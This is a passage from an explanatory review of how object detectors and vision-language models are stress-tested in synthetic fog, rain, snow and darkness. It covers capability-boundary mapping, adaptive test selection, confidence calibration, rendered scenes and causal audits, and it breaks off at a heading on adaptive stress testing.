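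Brightening never changed Faster R-CNN's output, even at full strength. Photographs on which the output never changes count as 1 in the average, the same as photographs on which the detector fails only at full strength, so a score near 1 may understate what the detector can tolerate.

"Failure" here means a change from the detector's own output on the clear photograph, so nobody has to label the photographs. The test therefore measures stability rather than accuracy. It doesn't count a pedestrian missed in both sunshine and fog as a failure, but it does count a van that the detector mislabels in sunshine and labels correctly in light rain. A program that drew the same box on every picture would score a perfect 1.

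The definition also assumes one detection per photograph. If a photograph shows ten cars, the tester has to decide whether missing one of them counts as a failure. If it does, crowded scenes will tend to fail sooner than scenes with few cars.

### Why the average is not a safe limit

Suppose a detector first fails on three photographs at fog strengths of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. The mean is 0.65, but at 0.60 the detector may already have lost the object in the first photograph. A fog limit that avoids all three failures has to be below 0.30. If the detector had first failed at 0.64, 0.65 and 0.66 instead, the mean would be the same, but a limit of 0.60 would be low enough.

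Pettersen and Zhu expect Faster R-CNN to fail in fog thicker than its score of 0.70, and warn against relying on it there. That is reasonable, but the detector may also fail in thinner fog, because 0.70 is a mean and the coefficients for individual photographs had a standard deviation of 0.18. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, the detector fails on about one photograph in six before the fog reaches 0.52. On the same assumption, Detectron2, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.25, fails on the same share before the fog reaches 0.29.

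Pettersen and Zhu suggest that a safe limit needs the standard deviation as well as the mean. A tester could also plot the share of photographs on which the detector has failed at each strength, like the item-response curves in PsyPhy, and choose a limit from the curve. With 100 photographs, the low end of the curve would be unreliable, because a limit meant to allow failures on 1% of photographs would depend on a single one.

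The scale used to set a condition's strength can also be uneven. Pettersen and Zhu plotted the detectors' average confidence as each condition got stronger. Confidence declined smoothly in fog, but in rain it dropped abruptly at about 40% strength and again at about 60%. In snow it fell sharply between 0 and 2.5%, then gradually rose again. All four detectors showed the same jumps, so Pettersen and Zhu attributed them to the software that draws the snow and rain. The low coefficients for snow may therefore partly reflect too large a first step in the artificial snow.

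They also trained models on altered images. This raised the coefficients at first, but the gains shrank as training went on, and too much training made the models less robust.

### Monotonic failure and faster searches

Failure is monotonic if a detector that fails at one strength of a condition such as fog also fails at every greater strength. When this holds, a tester can find the first failure by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle of the range and discarding the half that can't contain it. With 40 strengths, this takes at most six tests instead of 40.

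Binary search can give a badly wrong answer when a detector doesn't fail monotonically, meaning that it fails at one fog strength but succeeds at a higher one. For example, a detector might lose a car at fog strengths from 0.30 to 0.40, find it again, and lose it for good at 0.80. The first test, at 0.50, succeeds, so the search ignores everything below 0.50 and reports 0.80 as the first failure. Increasing the fog in small steps finds the failure at 0.30, though this method can still miss a failure range narrower than one step. Pettersen and Zhu wrote that it is unclear whether detectors fail monotonically, and used the slower step-by-step search.

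Saxena and colleagues often found vision-language models more accurate at a higher severity of a corruption than at a lower one. Frosted-glass blur reduced accuracy most at its mildest setting and least at its strongest, on both sets of questions. For accuracy to rise with severity, some answers that were wrong at a lower severity must have become right at a higher one.

Part of the problem is that a higher severity level doesn't always mean a worse condition. Fauzan and Surya estimated the equivalent visibility of ImageNet-C's fog in each of 1,000 images from the remaining contrast. Visibility fell at every step from severity 1 to severity 5 in only 52% of the images. A tester should check that the condition gets steadily worse before concluding that a model fails erratically.

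Testing in small steps matters most when a detector fails within a narrow range of conditions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested the YOLOv5m detector on videos of drones in the sky with fog added at ten strengths. The detector's average precision fell by 96% between the clear videos and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in the lighter half of the range. In one frame, it found the drone at the first two fog strengths and lost it at the third. Scores fell mainly because the detector missed drones altogether. Training on both foggy and clear images raised average precision by up to 0.32 but lowered the score on clear images by 9.1%, and the detector's performance still collapsed in the thickest fog.

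The fog in these videos was thickest at the centre of the picture and thinner towards the edges, whatever the picture showed. Most of the drones were also near the centre, because the camera operators were following them. The fog therefore obscured the drones more than their surroundings because of their position in the picture, not their distance from the camera.

### Fog that thickens with distance

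In real fog, distant objects fade before near ones. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), the work that introduced Foggy Cityscapes, uses a standard optical model to reproduce this effect. For each pixel,

I = R·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

R is the brightness of the pixel in the clear photograph, L is the brightness of the fog, and I is the resulting brightness of the pixel. The transmittance t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d, in metres, or β, which sets the thickness of the fog, increases. Visibility is the distance at which t has fallen to 5%, which equals 2.996/β.

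Li and colleagues use this model in ALONSO, their method for mapping a detector's capability boundary. They estimate the depth d of every pixel in the KITTI photographs and set the transmittance to exp(−0.06sd), where s is the fog strength from 0 to 1, so β = 0.06 at full strength. The table gives the transmittance for cars 10 and 50 metres away.

| Fog strength s | Visibility | Transmittance at 10 m | Transmittance at 50 m |
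|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 200 m | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 100 m | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 50 m | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Suppose the car at 50 metres differs from the road beside it by 0.20 in brightness. The fog adds the same amount of light to both, so only the transmittance affects the difference. The difference shrinks to 0.045 at half strength and to 0.01 at full strength, when the car is nearly invisible. The car at 10 metres keeps more than half of its contrast.

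Because the scale has a physical meaning, a tester can convert a result into metres of visibility. The figure depends on how visibility is defined. Fauzan and Surya put the limit of visibility at 2% of the original contrast instead of 5%, so fog with a visibility of 50 metres in the table would have a visibility of 65 metres in their study. The figure also depends on the estimated depths and on how closely such edits resemble real fog.

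### ALONSO's map of combined conditions

Separate coefficients for fog and rain are not enough to predict how a detector will perform in both at once. Li and colleagues therefore vary fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground together, each at nine strengths from 0 to 1. When they make the rain heavier, they keep the existing drops and add more, which avoids some of the sudden jumps that troubled Pettersen and Zhu.

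They test each condition alone, nine pairs and seven sets of three, leaving out any mixture of rain with falling snow. Together with the clear images this gives

1 + (5 × 8) + (9 × 8²) + (7 × 8³) = 4,201 settings

At each setting, they alter all 7,481 photographs, run the detector and compare its boxes with KITTI's labels. A box counts as correct if it has a confidence of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled vehicle. They compute a single F1 score from the total counts over all the photographs. The required score of 0.65 is the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reach on the clear images.

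| Detector | Settings passed, of 4,201 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 3,007 | 72% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,266 | 54% |
| RT-DETR-L | 489 | 12% |

These shares do not estimate how often a detector would work on real roads, because about 85% of the settings combine three conditions, and a mild mist counts as much as a snowstorm in thick fog. RT-DETR-L's count is low largely because its F1 on the clear images is only 0.049 above the required 0.65.

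### Estimating the scores between tests

Mapping three conditions together takes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 settings. The detector must run on 7,481 photographs at each setting, so one map requires about 5.5 million runs. ALONSO tests the detector at a small part of these settings and estimates the results for the rest with a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process fits a smooth surface to a few measurements and gives a margin of error for every other point. It assumes that similar settings give similar scores. In ALONSO, the assumed correlation between scores is about 0.87 for settings one grid step apart and about 0.11 for settings four steps apart. Estimates near a measurement therefore stay close to the measured score and have a small margin of error. The measurement has less influence on estimates further away, so their margins are wider.

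Unlike binary search, this approach allows F1 to fall and then rise again as conditions get harder, as long as it changes gradually. That assumption is more plausible for F1 over thousands of photographs, which varies much more smoothly than the result for any single photograph.

Engineers have long used such surfaces as fast substitutes for slow computer simulations. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of how long testing can take without one. If a system fails in 0.2% of cases, estimating that rate to within about a tenth of its value takes 50,000 random tests, or about 35 days at a minute per test.

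In one of Li and colleagues' examples, fog, low light and rain each had a strength of one third, which is not a point on the grid. After 64 measurements at other settings, the surface predicted an F1 of 0.687 for YOLO11s. When they ran the detector at this setting, its F1 was 0.680.

### Choosing the next test

The aim is to learn whether the detector's F1 score in each setting is above or below 0.65, so a precise score matters only near that threshold. For each unmeasured setting, ALONSO divides the difference between the estimated F1 and 0.65 by the estimate's standard deviation, and converts the result into a probability p that the detector passes. The uncertainty about that setting is measured by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when passing and failing are equally likely and close to 0 when the outcome is nearly certain.

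The total doubt, U, is the sum of p(1 − p) over the whole grid. ALONSO evaluates up to 16 candidate settings: the eight closest to the boundary relative to their margins and the eight with the widest margins. It calculates how much measuring each candidate should lower U on average, then measures the one with the largest expected drop. Bect and colleagues developed this kind of rule, which they call stepwise uncertainty reduction, to estimate how likely a system is to fail.

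Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with a run with YOLO11s on the 81 combinations of fog and low light. After seven measurements, the estimated F1 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 was 0.658, with a standard deviation of 0.078, so the probability of passing was 0.54. A measurement there would remove 0.25 of doubt at that setting and, on average, another 1.28 at the other settings. ALONSO then measured an F1 of 0.643 at that setting, which counted as a failure.

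By the fifteenth measurement, the surface was much better known, and ALONSO chose fog 0.375 at the same low light, although that setting was already 82% likely to pass. The outcome at the runner-up setting was less certain, but measuring it would have resolved less uncertainty about the rest of the grid. The chosen setting passed with a score of 0.668. A straight line between the two results puts the boundary at a fog strength of 0.465, or a visibility of about 107 metres, at that light level.

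The choice of tests matters. With the same number of measurements and the same kind of surface, ALONSO made 23 wrong decisions out of 9,120 at settings between the grid points, compared with 132 for randomly chosen tests and 87 for an evenly spaced grid. The exact rule for choosing tests matters less. One version of HiddenGems, an earlier method that alternates between testing near the estimated boundary and testing far from previous measurements, made about 26 wrong decisions between the grid points and was slightly better than ALONSO on them.

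Much of the benefit comes from the fitted surface. When Li and colleagues kept the random tests but gave each unmeasured setting the pass or fail result of its nearest measured neighbour, 8.8% of decisions were wrong. Fitting the Gaussian process to the same tests cut that to 3.3%. The error rates for settings between grid points may be slightly too low, because the researchers had already looked at those settings while developing the method.

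### When to stop, and what early stopping misses

ALONSO can stop testing before it has measured the whole grid. After each test, it counts the unmeasured settings whose 90% interval for F1 includes 0.65, and it stops once this count has been at most 10% of the grid three times in a row. On a grid of 729 settings, up to 72 can remain unresolved.

In 190 runs with three conditions and a boundary to find, ALONSO stopped after an average of 69.3 tests, less than a tenth of the 729 in the full grid. The reduction is much smaller on smaller grids. In a matched comparison, it was about fourfold for two conditions, and one condition left little room for reduction because the full grid has only nine settings.

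Li and colleagues had also measured the full grids, so they could check each map when testing stopped. They allowed at most 5% of the true failures to appear as passes, and at most 5% of the true passes to appear as failures. ALONSO met both limits in 188 of the 190 runs. Another rule, expected feasibility, stopped one test earlier on average but met both limits in only 174 runs, and random testing met them in 44.

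The two runs that fell short both involved Faster R-CNN in weather that it nearly always handled. In one, the detector failed at only six settings, and the map showed one of them as a pass. In the other, the map missed one of 13 failures. One error is negligible among 729 settings, but in the first run it was a sixth of the failures. The stopping rule can't prevent this because it allows 72 settings to remain unresolved, far more than the six in that failure region.

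A stricter rule would reduce the risk but require more tests. A more serious limitation is the assumption that scores change smoothly across conditions. If a detector failed in a small range of conditions surrounded by good scores, the fitted surface could predict good scores there too, with a narrow margin of error, and nothing would prompt a test. Finding rare sequences of events that end in failure requires a different kind of search.

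### Why the boundary belongs to one detector

Li and colleagues tested whether companies could map one detector and reuse the result for another. They swapped the fitted surfaces between detectors and kept the choice of tests the same. Wrong decisions rose from 0.95% with a detector's own surface to 34.5% with another detector's.

Some detectors perform better overall than others, so the researchers also tried one shared surface that they could shift up or down for each detector. This reduced the errors to 12.3% with the same total number of tests, and to 5.2% with three times as many. The remaining error comes from differences in the surfaces' shape, which a uniform shift can't reproduce. For example, fog may degrade one detector more, while darkness degrades another more.

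The two studies also differ on which design is better. In Pettersen and Zhu's test, Faster R-CNN did far better than both YOLO models. In Li and colleagues' test, YOLO11s passed 769 settings that Faster R-CNN failed, while Faster R-CNN passed 28 that YOLO11s failed.

The main reason is probably that the two studies judge detectors by different standards. Pettersen and Zhu compare a detector's output with its own output on the clear photograph, so a detector that changes little does well. Li and colleagues require every detector to reach the same F1 score, so one that starts with a higher score can lose more and still pass. In Li and colleagues' data, at fog 0.5 with full low light, YOLO11s kept 82% of its score in clear conditions, Faster R-CNN 90% and RT-DETR-L 95%. YOLO11s therefore comes last of the three there as well when each detector is compared with its own clear score.

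Mahin and colleagues found the same reversal on real photographs. YOLO11m averaged 0.509 across fog, rain, snow and night, while Faster R-CNN averaged 0.450. But Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score and YOLO11m kept 75%. The ranking therefore depends on whether detectors are compared by their scores in bad weather or by how much of their clear-weather scores they keep. The score in bad weather is usually more useful for choosing a car's detector.

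The choice of conditions widened the gap in Pettersen and Zhu's study. They tested shadow, sun flare and brightening, which Li and colleagues did not, and Faster R-CNN had its largest leads under some of these conditions. Without these three, its lead over YOLOv11s shrinks from 28 percentage points to 15. The two studies also used different photographs and editing software, and perhaps different versions of the detectors, so the standard of comparison may not explain all of the remaining difference.

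### From thousands of scenes to a new frame

A boundary for 7,481 photographs describes the detector's performance on the whole set, but on a single frame, one missed car can change the score a lot. In three neighbouring frames from one KITTI drive, with both fog and low light at 0.25, YOLO11s found two, then one, then two of the four vehicles. Its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40, below the required score, and then rose above it again to 0.67.

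Li and colleagues tried to predict the boundary for a new frame from its clear image. They used DINOv2, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. A small network trained on measured frames uses this list and the detector's identity to estimate F1 at all 729 combinations of fog, low light and rain. ALONSO then adjusts the estimate using results from similar-looking frames on the same drive.

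With no weather tests on the new frame, this method correctly predicted pass or fail at 77.76% of settings, compared with 66.00% when every frame was given the average result for its drive. The researchers then measured the new frame at four settings, the clear image and three mixtures of weather, and used the prediction errors at those settings to correct the estimates for the rest. This raised accuracy to 81.95%, with gains on all 40 drives.

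The method is still too inaccurate to decide on its own whether a car may drive on. After the four tests, it still classified 16% of the settings where the detector fails as passes, down from 22%. The frames also came from drives already represented in the method's data. When Li and colleagues withheld a continuous stretch of a drive instead of scattered frames, copying the results of the most similar known frame gave 38.7% wrong decisions, up from 24.1%. That was slightly worse than using the drive's average. They leave open whether the boundaries also hold in natural weather on a new route.

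### Confidence as a warning sign

This testing is necessary because a detector's confidence does not reliably fall when the detector is about to fail. Faster R-CNN labelled a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999. A rule that handed control to the driver whenever confidence dropped below 0.9, or even 0.99, would have let that error through. There is also no score to check for a vehicle that the detector misses, or for weather that nobody has tested yet.

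One case can't show how common such errors are. The expected calibration error is a broader measure. To calculate it, the tester groups the boxes by confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A detector has an error of 0 if these two values match at every confidence level, so that 80% of its boxes with 0.8 confidence are correct, for example.

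| Detector | Clear | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Mahin and colleagues found that, on real photographs, the confidence scores of Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in rain and at night. YOLO11m's scores were very well calibrated in all these conditions, and slightly better at night than by day. Yet YOLO11m missed 40% of the cars at night, compared with 24% in clear weather. Calibration error is calculated only from the boxes a detector draws, so it can stay close to zero while the detector misses more of the traffic.

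Vision-language models have a related problem, although they always give an answer. Fauzan and Surya drew a red box around an object in each of 1,000 photographs, added depth-based fog, and asked five small models to pick the object's name from four options. They measured each model's confidence both by the probability it assigned to its chosen option and by its own rating, from 0 to 100, of how sure it was.

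At a visibility of about two metres, none of the five models did better than with a blank image. Four still gave their chosen option an average probability of 0.68 to 0.84 and reported confidence scores of 61 to 100 out of 100. The fifth, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, but it was underconfident even in light fog. The researchers asked two of the models to give a low number if the image was unclear, but this did not help.

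The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well in light fog, with a visibility of 62.5 metres, but hardly better than chance in the thickest fog. When visibility in fog or murky water was about 16 metres or less, three of the models were right only 45–50% of the time on answers to which they gave a probability of at least 0.9. The models had 2 to 5 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

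Offering the models a way to decline worked better. When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four confident models chose it for 85–97% of questions at a visibility of 7.8 metres, where most of their answers would have been wrong. The smallest Qwen model declined 85% of the time with this wording but only 53% with "I don't know". SmolVLM2 chose the longer wording even for 96% of the questions about clear photographs. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object was a bicycle, the four confident models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres and nearly always answered "no" as the fog thickened.

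## Rendered scenes that separate one cause of failure from another

A tester who adds fog to a photograph can choose how thick the fog is, but can't easily turn a car around, move the camera or put the sun behind the car. In a computer-rendered scene, the tester can change all of these. The tester builds the scene from three-dimensional models of objects, gives their surfaces colours and materials, and places lights and a virtual camera. A program called a renderer then calculates how much light reaches each pixel. To change only the viewpoint, the tester moves the camera and renders the scene again. No one has to label the images by hand, because the program already has the position of every object.

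Two renderings can also show the same street and differ only in their light, so a difference in a model's results can't be due to a change of street. Comparisons between real photographs can leave that possibility open, as with Mahin and colleagues' clear and night images, which showed different streets. The drawback is that rendered images are artificial, and a model may fail because of a quirk of the rendering that no real camera would produce.

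### 3DB

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022) presented a general tool for such experiments, built on the graphics program Blender. The user supplies 3D models of objects and backgrounds to place them against, then picks "controls", the properties to vary. Some controls change the scene before rendering, including the object's orientation and texture, the zoom and the lighting. Others alter the rendered image, for example by applying the corruptions from ImageNet-C.

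A search policy determines which combinations of settings to render, such as every point on a grid or a random sample. The tool renders each combination, runs the model on the image, and stores the settings with the model's output. The user can group the results by any setting, for example to get the accuracy at each zoom level averaged over all backgrounds.

Leclerc and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, a classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs, using 3D models of objects from 16 classes. They first rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. The classifier recognised the baseball and the lemon every time, but the bowl only 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4%. It recognised 84% of real photographs of bowls and 42% of those of mugs. A low score for either rendered object may therefore be partly due to the 3D model, which matters because the most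 detailed experiments used the mug.

The tool separated several kinds of brittleness that earlier researchers had studied one at a time, each with its own software:

| Property changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Background | Average accuracy was five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard |
| Texture | Animal-skin textures cut accuracy by 90–95% on images the classifier had got right |
| Orientation | Accuracy varied widely for a drill, and much less for a tennis ball |
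| Zoom and background together | An orange at 2× zoom was easy to classify in general, but not in one sunlit mountain scene |

The last row is a failure that neither setting would reveal by itself.

In the background experiment, which used 408 backgrounds, the classifier recognised mugs best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities. If it had relied on context, it should have done best indoors, where mugs usually are. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter seems to have mattered more than whether a mug belonged there.

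Context inside the mug did affect the predictions. Accuracy dropped when the interior was visible, and Leclerc and colleagues suspected this was because ImageNet's mugs usually contain coffee. They wrote a new control that could fill the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered each mixture from the same viewpoints. The predicted label stayed the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while adding water or milk made "bucket", "cup" or "pill bottle" more likely. Only the liquid changed, so it caused the change in label. The experiment supports the suspicion about ImageNet less directly, because nobody retrained the classifier on photographs of empty mugs.

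### Rebuilding the scenes with physical objects

Leclerc and colleagues then checked whether failures in the renderings would also occur in a real room. Using 3D models of a studio and various household objects, they searched for poses and positions in which ResNet-18 classified the object correctly or incorrectly. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes of each kind. They rebuilt all ten in the studio, using a phone app to line up the object with the rendering, and photographed them.

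The classifier's results on the photograph and the rendering matched in 85% of cases. Half of the chosen renderings were failures, so chance agreement would be 50% regardless of the classifier's accuracy on the photographs. On the κ scale used for error consistency, 85% agreement is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.7, which is strong.

About one prediction in seven was still wrong. Predictions were less reliable for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl, the mug and a sandal, probably because shiny surfaces are hard to reproduce. The 2021 preprint of *3DB* adds that the researchers had adjusted the textures by hand, because 3D scanning tends to record reflections as part of an object's colour. The check also covered only one classifier in one indoor room and varied only the object's position and pose, so it is good evidence about unusual viewpoints but provides none about rendered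 fog or rain.

### A stop sign in fog, in darkness and behind an ambulance

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology varied weather, occlusion and distance together in one driving task, using the CARLA driving simulator. A car approaches a stop sign on a straight road at 30 miles per hour, and five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) process images from the car's front camera to detect the sign.

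The requirement comes from the distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking, and the second is the braking distance. With a one-second reaction on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the total is about 26 metres, and the study used 25.55. The detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign, and then stay there.

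The first round used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction. It combined them with four views of the sign: unobstructed, slightly hidden by an ambulance, more hidden by the ambulance, and camouflaged by a fire engine behind the sign. That makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. Every combination occurs once, so the scenes with thick fog have the same mix of rain, cloud, sun positions and views of the sign as the scenes without fog. Any difference between the averages for these two groups is due to the fog.

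Fog density and the sun's height were the most influential weather settings. In all four views of the sign, YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog thickened. It varied most when the fog was thickest and the sun was below the horizon.

Vassilev and colleagues ranked the settings mainly by this spread in confidence. If every detector misses the sign, all the confidences are zero and so is the spread, so the worst condition can look harmless. They point out this problem, and a tester also needs the average confidence to avoid it.

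The scenes they describe in detail suggest that a parked ambulance can matter more than the weather.

| Scene | Distance from the sign when average confidence reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day, nothing in the way | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, ambulance | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, ambulance | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain by day, ambulance | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, ambulance | 11–12 m |

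The ambulance alone delayed detection by at least 12 metres, and the weather added at most about 2.5 metres. This is probably because the ambulance covers part of the sign until the car is close, and at that range even fog hides little. These results come from only a few of the 972 scenes, so they can't show how the two effects compare in general.

A second round of 1,056 scenes used the full range of weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and a sign with altered colours and texture. The average confidence in the altered sign at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in clear weather and about 0.02 in thick fog under a low sun.

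The test is too easy in the rain scenes because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. With the friction they give for wet asphalt (f = 0.25), their formula gives a stopping distance of 50.72 metres. A detector that finds the sign at 30 metres in the rain passes their test, but the car might not stop in time.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, the stopping distance was 19 metres. All five detectors missed the sign at that distance, and their average confidence didn't reach 0.75 until about 13 metres. At 10 miles per hour, average confidence rose above 0.75 at 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The simulator had also produced sudden drops in confidence, but two runs are too few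 to confirm its numbers. Both runs tested occlusion, so the ranking of fog and low sun depends on CARLA's simplified weather.

### The same drone in snow and in sunshine

In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (August 2026) used matched scenes to test detectors that look for drones over cities. They took 15 simulated flights from an existing dataset and rendered them again in Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves. Each new frame has a clear-weather counterpart with the same drone, pose, camera position and buildings. They ran standard YOLO detectors on both versions without training them on the new images.

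Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points, and fog raised it by 12.7. The false discovery rate, the share of the detectors' boxes that contain no drone, hardly changed in either condition.

This pattern helps distinguish between two ways snow could harm a detector, by making it mistake flakes for drones or by making it miss real drones. Suppose that in 1,000 clear images with one drone each, a detector finds 900 drones and draws 30 false boxes, a false discovery rate of 3.2%. If it misses 158 more drones in snow, it finds 742, and the number of false boxes has to fall to about 25 for the false discovery rate to stay at 3.2%. The detector is drawing fewer correct boxes and fewer false ones, so mistaking snowflakes for drones can't be the main problem.

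Lenhard and colleagues conclude that snow and fog make the drone stand out too little to reach the detection threshold. Average precision, which takes account of boxes at all levels of confidence, fits this explanation, as it fell by only 8.1 points in snow (with a minimum IoU of 0.25). The detector may therefore still have drawn boxes around some of the missed drones, but with confidence below the threshold. Lowering the threshold in snow might recover them, but it would also produce more false alarms.

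Operators could also miss this pattern, because guards notice false alarms but a missed drone leaves no record. A site that judged its detector by false alarms would see nothing unusual during a snowstorm. Falling leaves had the opposite effect, increasing the false discovery rate while barely changing average precision.

The paired images differ in more than falling snow. Lenhard and colleagues also dimmed the sunlight and cooled the colours in bad weather, as a real snowstorm would, so the 15.8 points reflect the whole look of a snowy day, not just the flakes. The clear images also show spring or summer, while the snowy ones show winter scenes with bare trees. Comparing the snowy images with the new dataset's 2,600 sunny winter images would remove the effect of season. The study did not include a test on real drones in falling snow or fog.

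Rain with a little fog lowered average precision less than rain alone did. The two sets of images differ in rain intensity and lighting, so this doesn't prove that fog helps.

### How low light leads to blur and noise

Neither simulator reproduces everything that a camera does in bad conditions. Lenhard and colleagues' images have no sensor noise, and CARLA's have no motion blur even at high speed. Both defects matter most in the dark, because a real camera reacts to low light by changing its settings. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, describe these reactions with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In words, the diagram for a camera at dusk looks like this:

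- low light → longer exposure time → motion blur
- low light → higher sensor gain (the ISO setting) → noise
- low light → wider aperture → less of the scene in focus

The settings also affect one another. If an engineer limits the exposure time to reduce blur, the camera has to raise the gain, which makes the picture noisier. Darkness therefore harms a model in several ways at once, and reducing one makes another worse. In CARLA, a low sun darkens the picture without adding the blur of a long exposure, so the stop-sign study may understate how much night-time driving affects a detector.

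ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks test effects such as blur and noise separately. Drenkow and colleagues instead want to measure the influence of what causes those effects, partly because an engineer can't set the amount of blur on a moving car but can limit the exposure time.

### Estimating the effect of one factor

An audit of this kind estimates the average causal effect (ACE) of each factor. For a factor V that changes from a to b,

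ACE = E[M | do(V = b)] − E[M | do(V = a)]

M is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its average E[M] is the accuracy. The notation do(V = b) means setting V to b in every image, regardless of what would normally determine it, and letting everything V affects change in response. A tester can do exactly this with a renderer, but can't change the gain in an ordinary photograph after it is taken, and so has to estimate the effect from the available images.

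Comparing all high-gain photographs with all low-gain ones gives the wrong answer, because most high-gain photographs were taken in the dark. Suppose a camera takes 500 photographs by day and 500 at night, and a classifier has the following accuracy on them.

| Light | Low gain | High gain |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% (400 photographs) | 85% (100 photographs) |
| Night | 60% (100 photographs) | 55% (400 photographs) |

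Accuracy is 84% over all the low-gain photographs and 61% over all the high-gain ones, a gap of 23 points. At either light level, the difference between low and high gain is only 5 points, and the rest of the gap is due to darkness.

The audit makes this correction for many factors at once. The tester uses the diagram to find which other factors influence both the factor under study and the classifier's accuracy. In this example, that is the light. A statistical model then learns to predict, from the gain and the light, whether the classifier will be right. For each photograph, it makes one prediction with the gain set high and one with the gain set low, leaving the light unchanged. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions, here −5 points.

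The diagram also shows when a variable should not be held fixed. An audit of darkness that held exposure time constant would leave out the harm darkness causes through motion blur, and so would underestimate the total harm.

Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on images for which they could work out the true effect of each corruption. They drew ten random diagrams, each linking five corruptions such as noise, blur and low contrast, and applied the resulting mixtures to ImageNet photographs. They found a corruption's true effect by making the images again, once with it absent from all of them and once with it present in all of them. Across three classifiers, the estimates from the original mixtures were off by 0.8 to 0.9 points on average, while a typical effect was about −5 points. Individual errors could be larger. For the classifier ConvNext-B, the true effect of impulse noise in one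 mixture was −12.5 points, and the estimate was −9.8.

Mistakes in the diagram's arrows also had little effect on the estimates. Leaving out up to four arrows added less than half a point to the average error, and adding unnecessary arrows made almost no difference. However, the experiment did not test the effect of leaving out a whole factor. On real photographs, an unrecorded cause such as dirt on the lens could bias the estimates, and no choice of arrows among the recorded factors would correct that.

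### Why testing each corruption separately can mislead

The ten mixtures can also be compared directly with the usual tests, which apply one corruption at a time. The table shows how many points of accuracy ResNet-50 lost when a corruption went from absent to its mildest level, according to Drenkow and colleagues.

| Corruption | Applied alone | Within the mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 29.1 | 6.3 to 12.5 |
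| Low contrast | 14.1 | 23.2 to 28.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.6 | −0.2 to 9.8 |

Impulse noise does twice as much damage as low contrast when each is applied alone, but in the mixtures low contrast does about twice as much damage as impulse noise, or more. A developer who relied on the separate tests would first make the classifier resistant to noise, which would be the wrong priority in conditions like these mixtures.

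Noise probably matters less in a mixture because the other corruptions have already caused many of the errors it would cause alone. Low contrast may matter more because the same amount of noise hides more of a faint image than of a high-contrast one. In some diagrams, a corruption makes others more severe, so its effect includes theirs. The effect of a corruption depends on the conditions around it as well as on the classifier, so a tester has to measure it in a mixture that resembles the conditions where the model will work.

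To mix conditions more realistically, Drenkow and colleagues rendered simple coloured shapes in Blender with linked settings for light, exposure, aperture and noise. They tested six models that divide a picture into separate objects. GNM and SPAIR had almost the same average score (57.8 and 57.5), but a change in lighting shifted GNM's score by 12.7 points and SPAIR's by only 3.1. This result is less certain than those on ImageNet photographs, because a different pair of models ranked highest in the 2024 preprint. The researchers also set the strengths of the links at random, so the virtual camera does not respond to darkness as a real one would.

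All of these audits used simulated conditions. An audit of real photographs needs the exposure time, gain and aperture for every image. Cameras normally store these values in the image file, but the makers of public datasets usually remove them, sometimes to protect privacy or save space.

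## Automated search for failures, and what a finite number of tests can show

A grid of settings works well for a condition that stays the same throughout a test, such as steady fog. But rain disturbs a moving car's sensors differently from moment to moment, and a failure may require a particular sequence of disturbances. With only ten possible disturbances at each of 20 moments, there are 10²⁰ sequences, too many to run. Researchers therefore use search algorithms that choose each new test based on earlier results.

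### Adaptive stress testing

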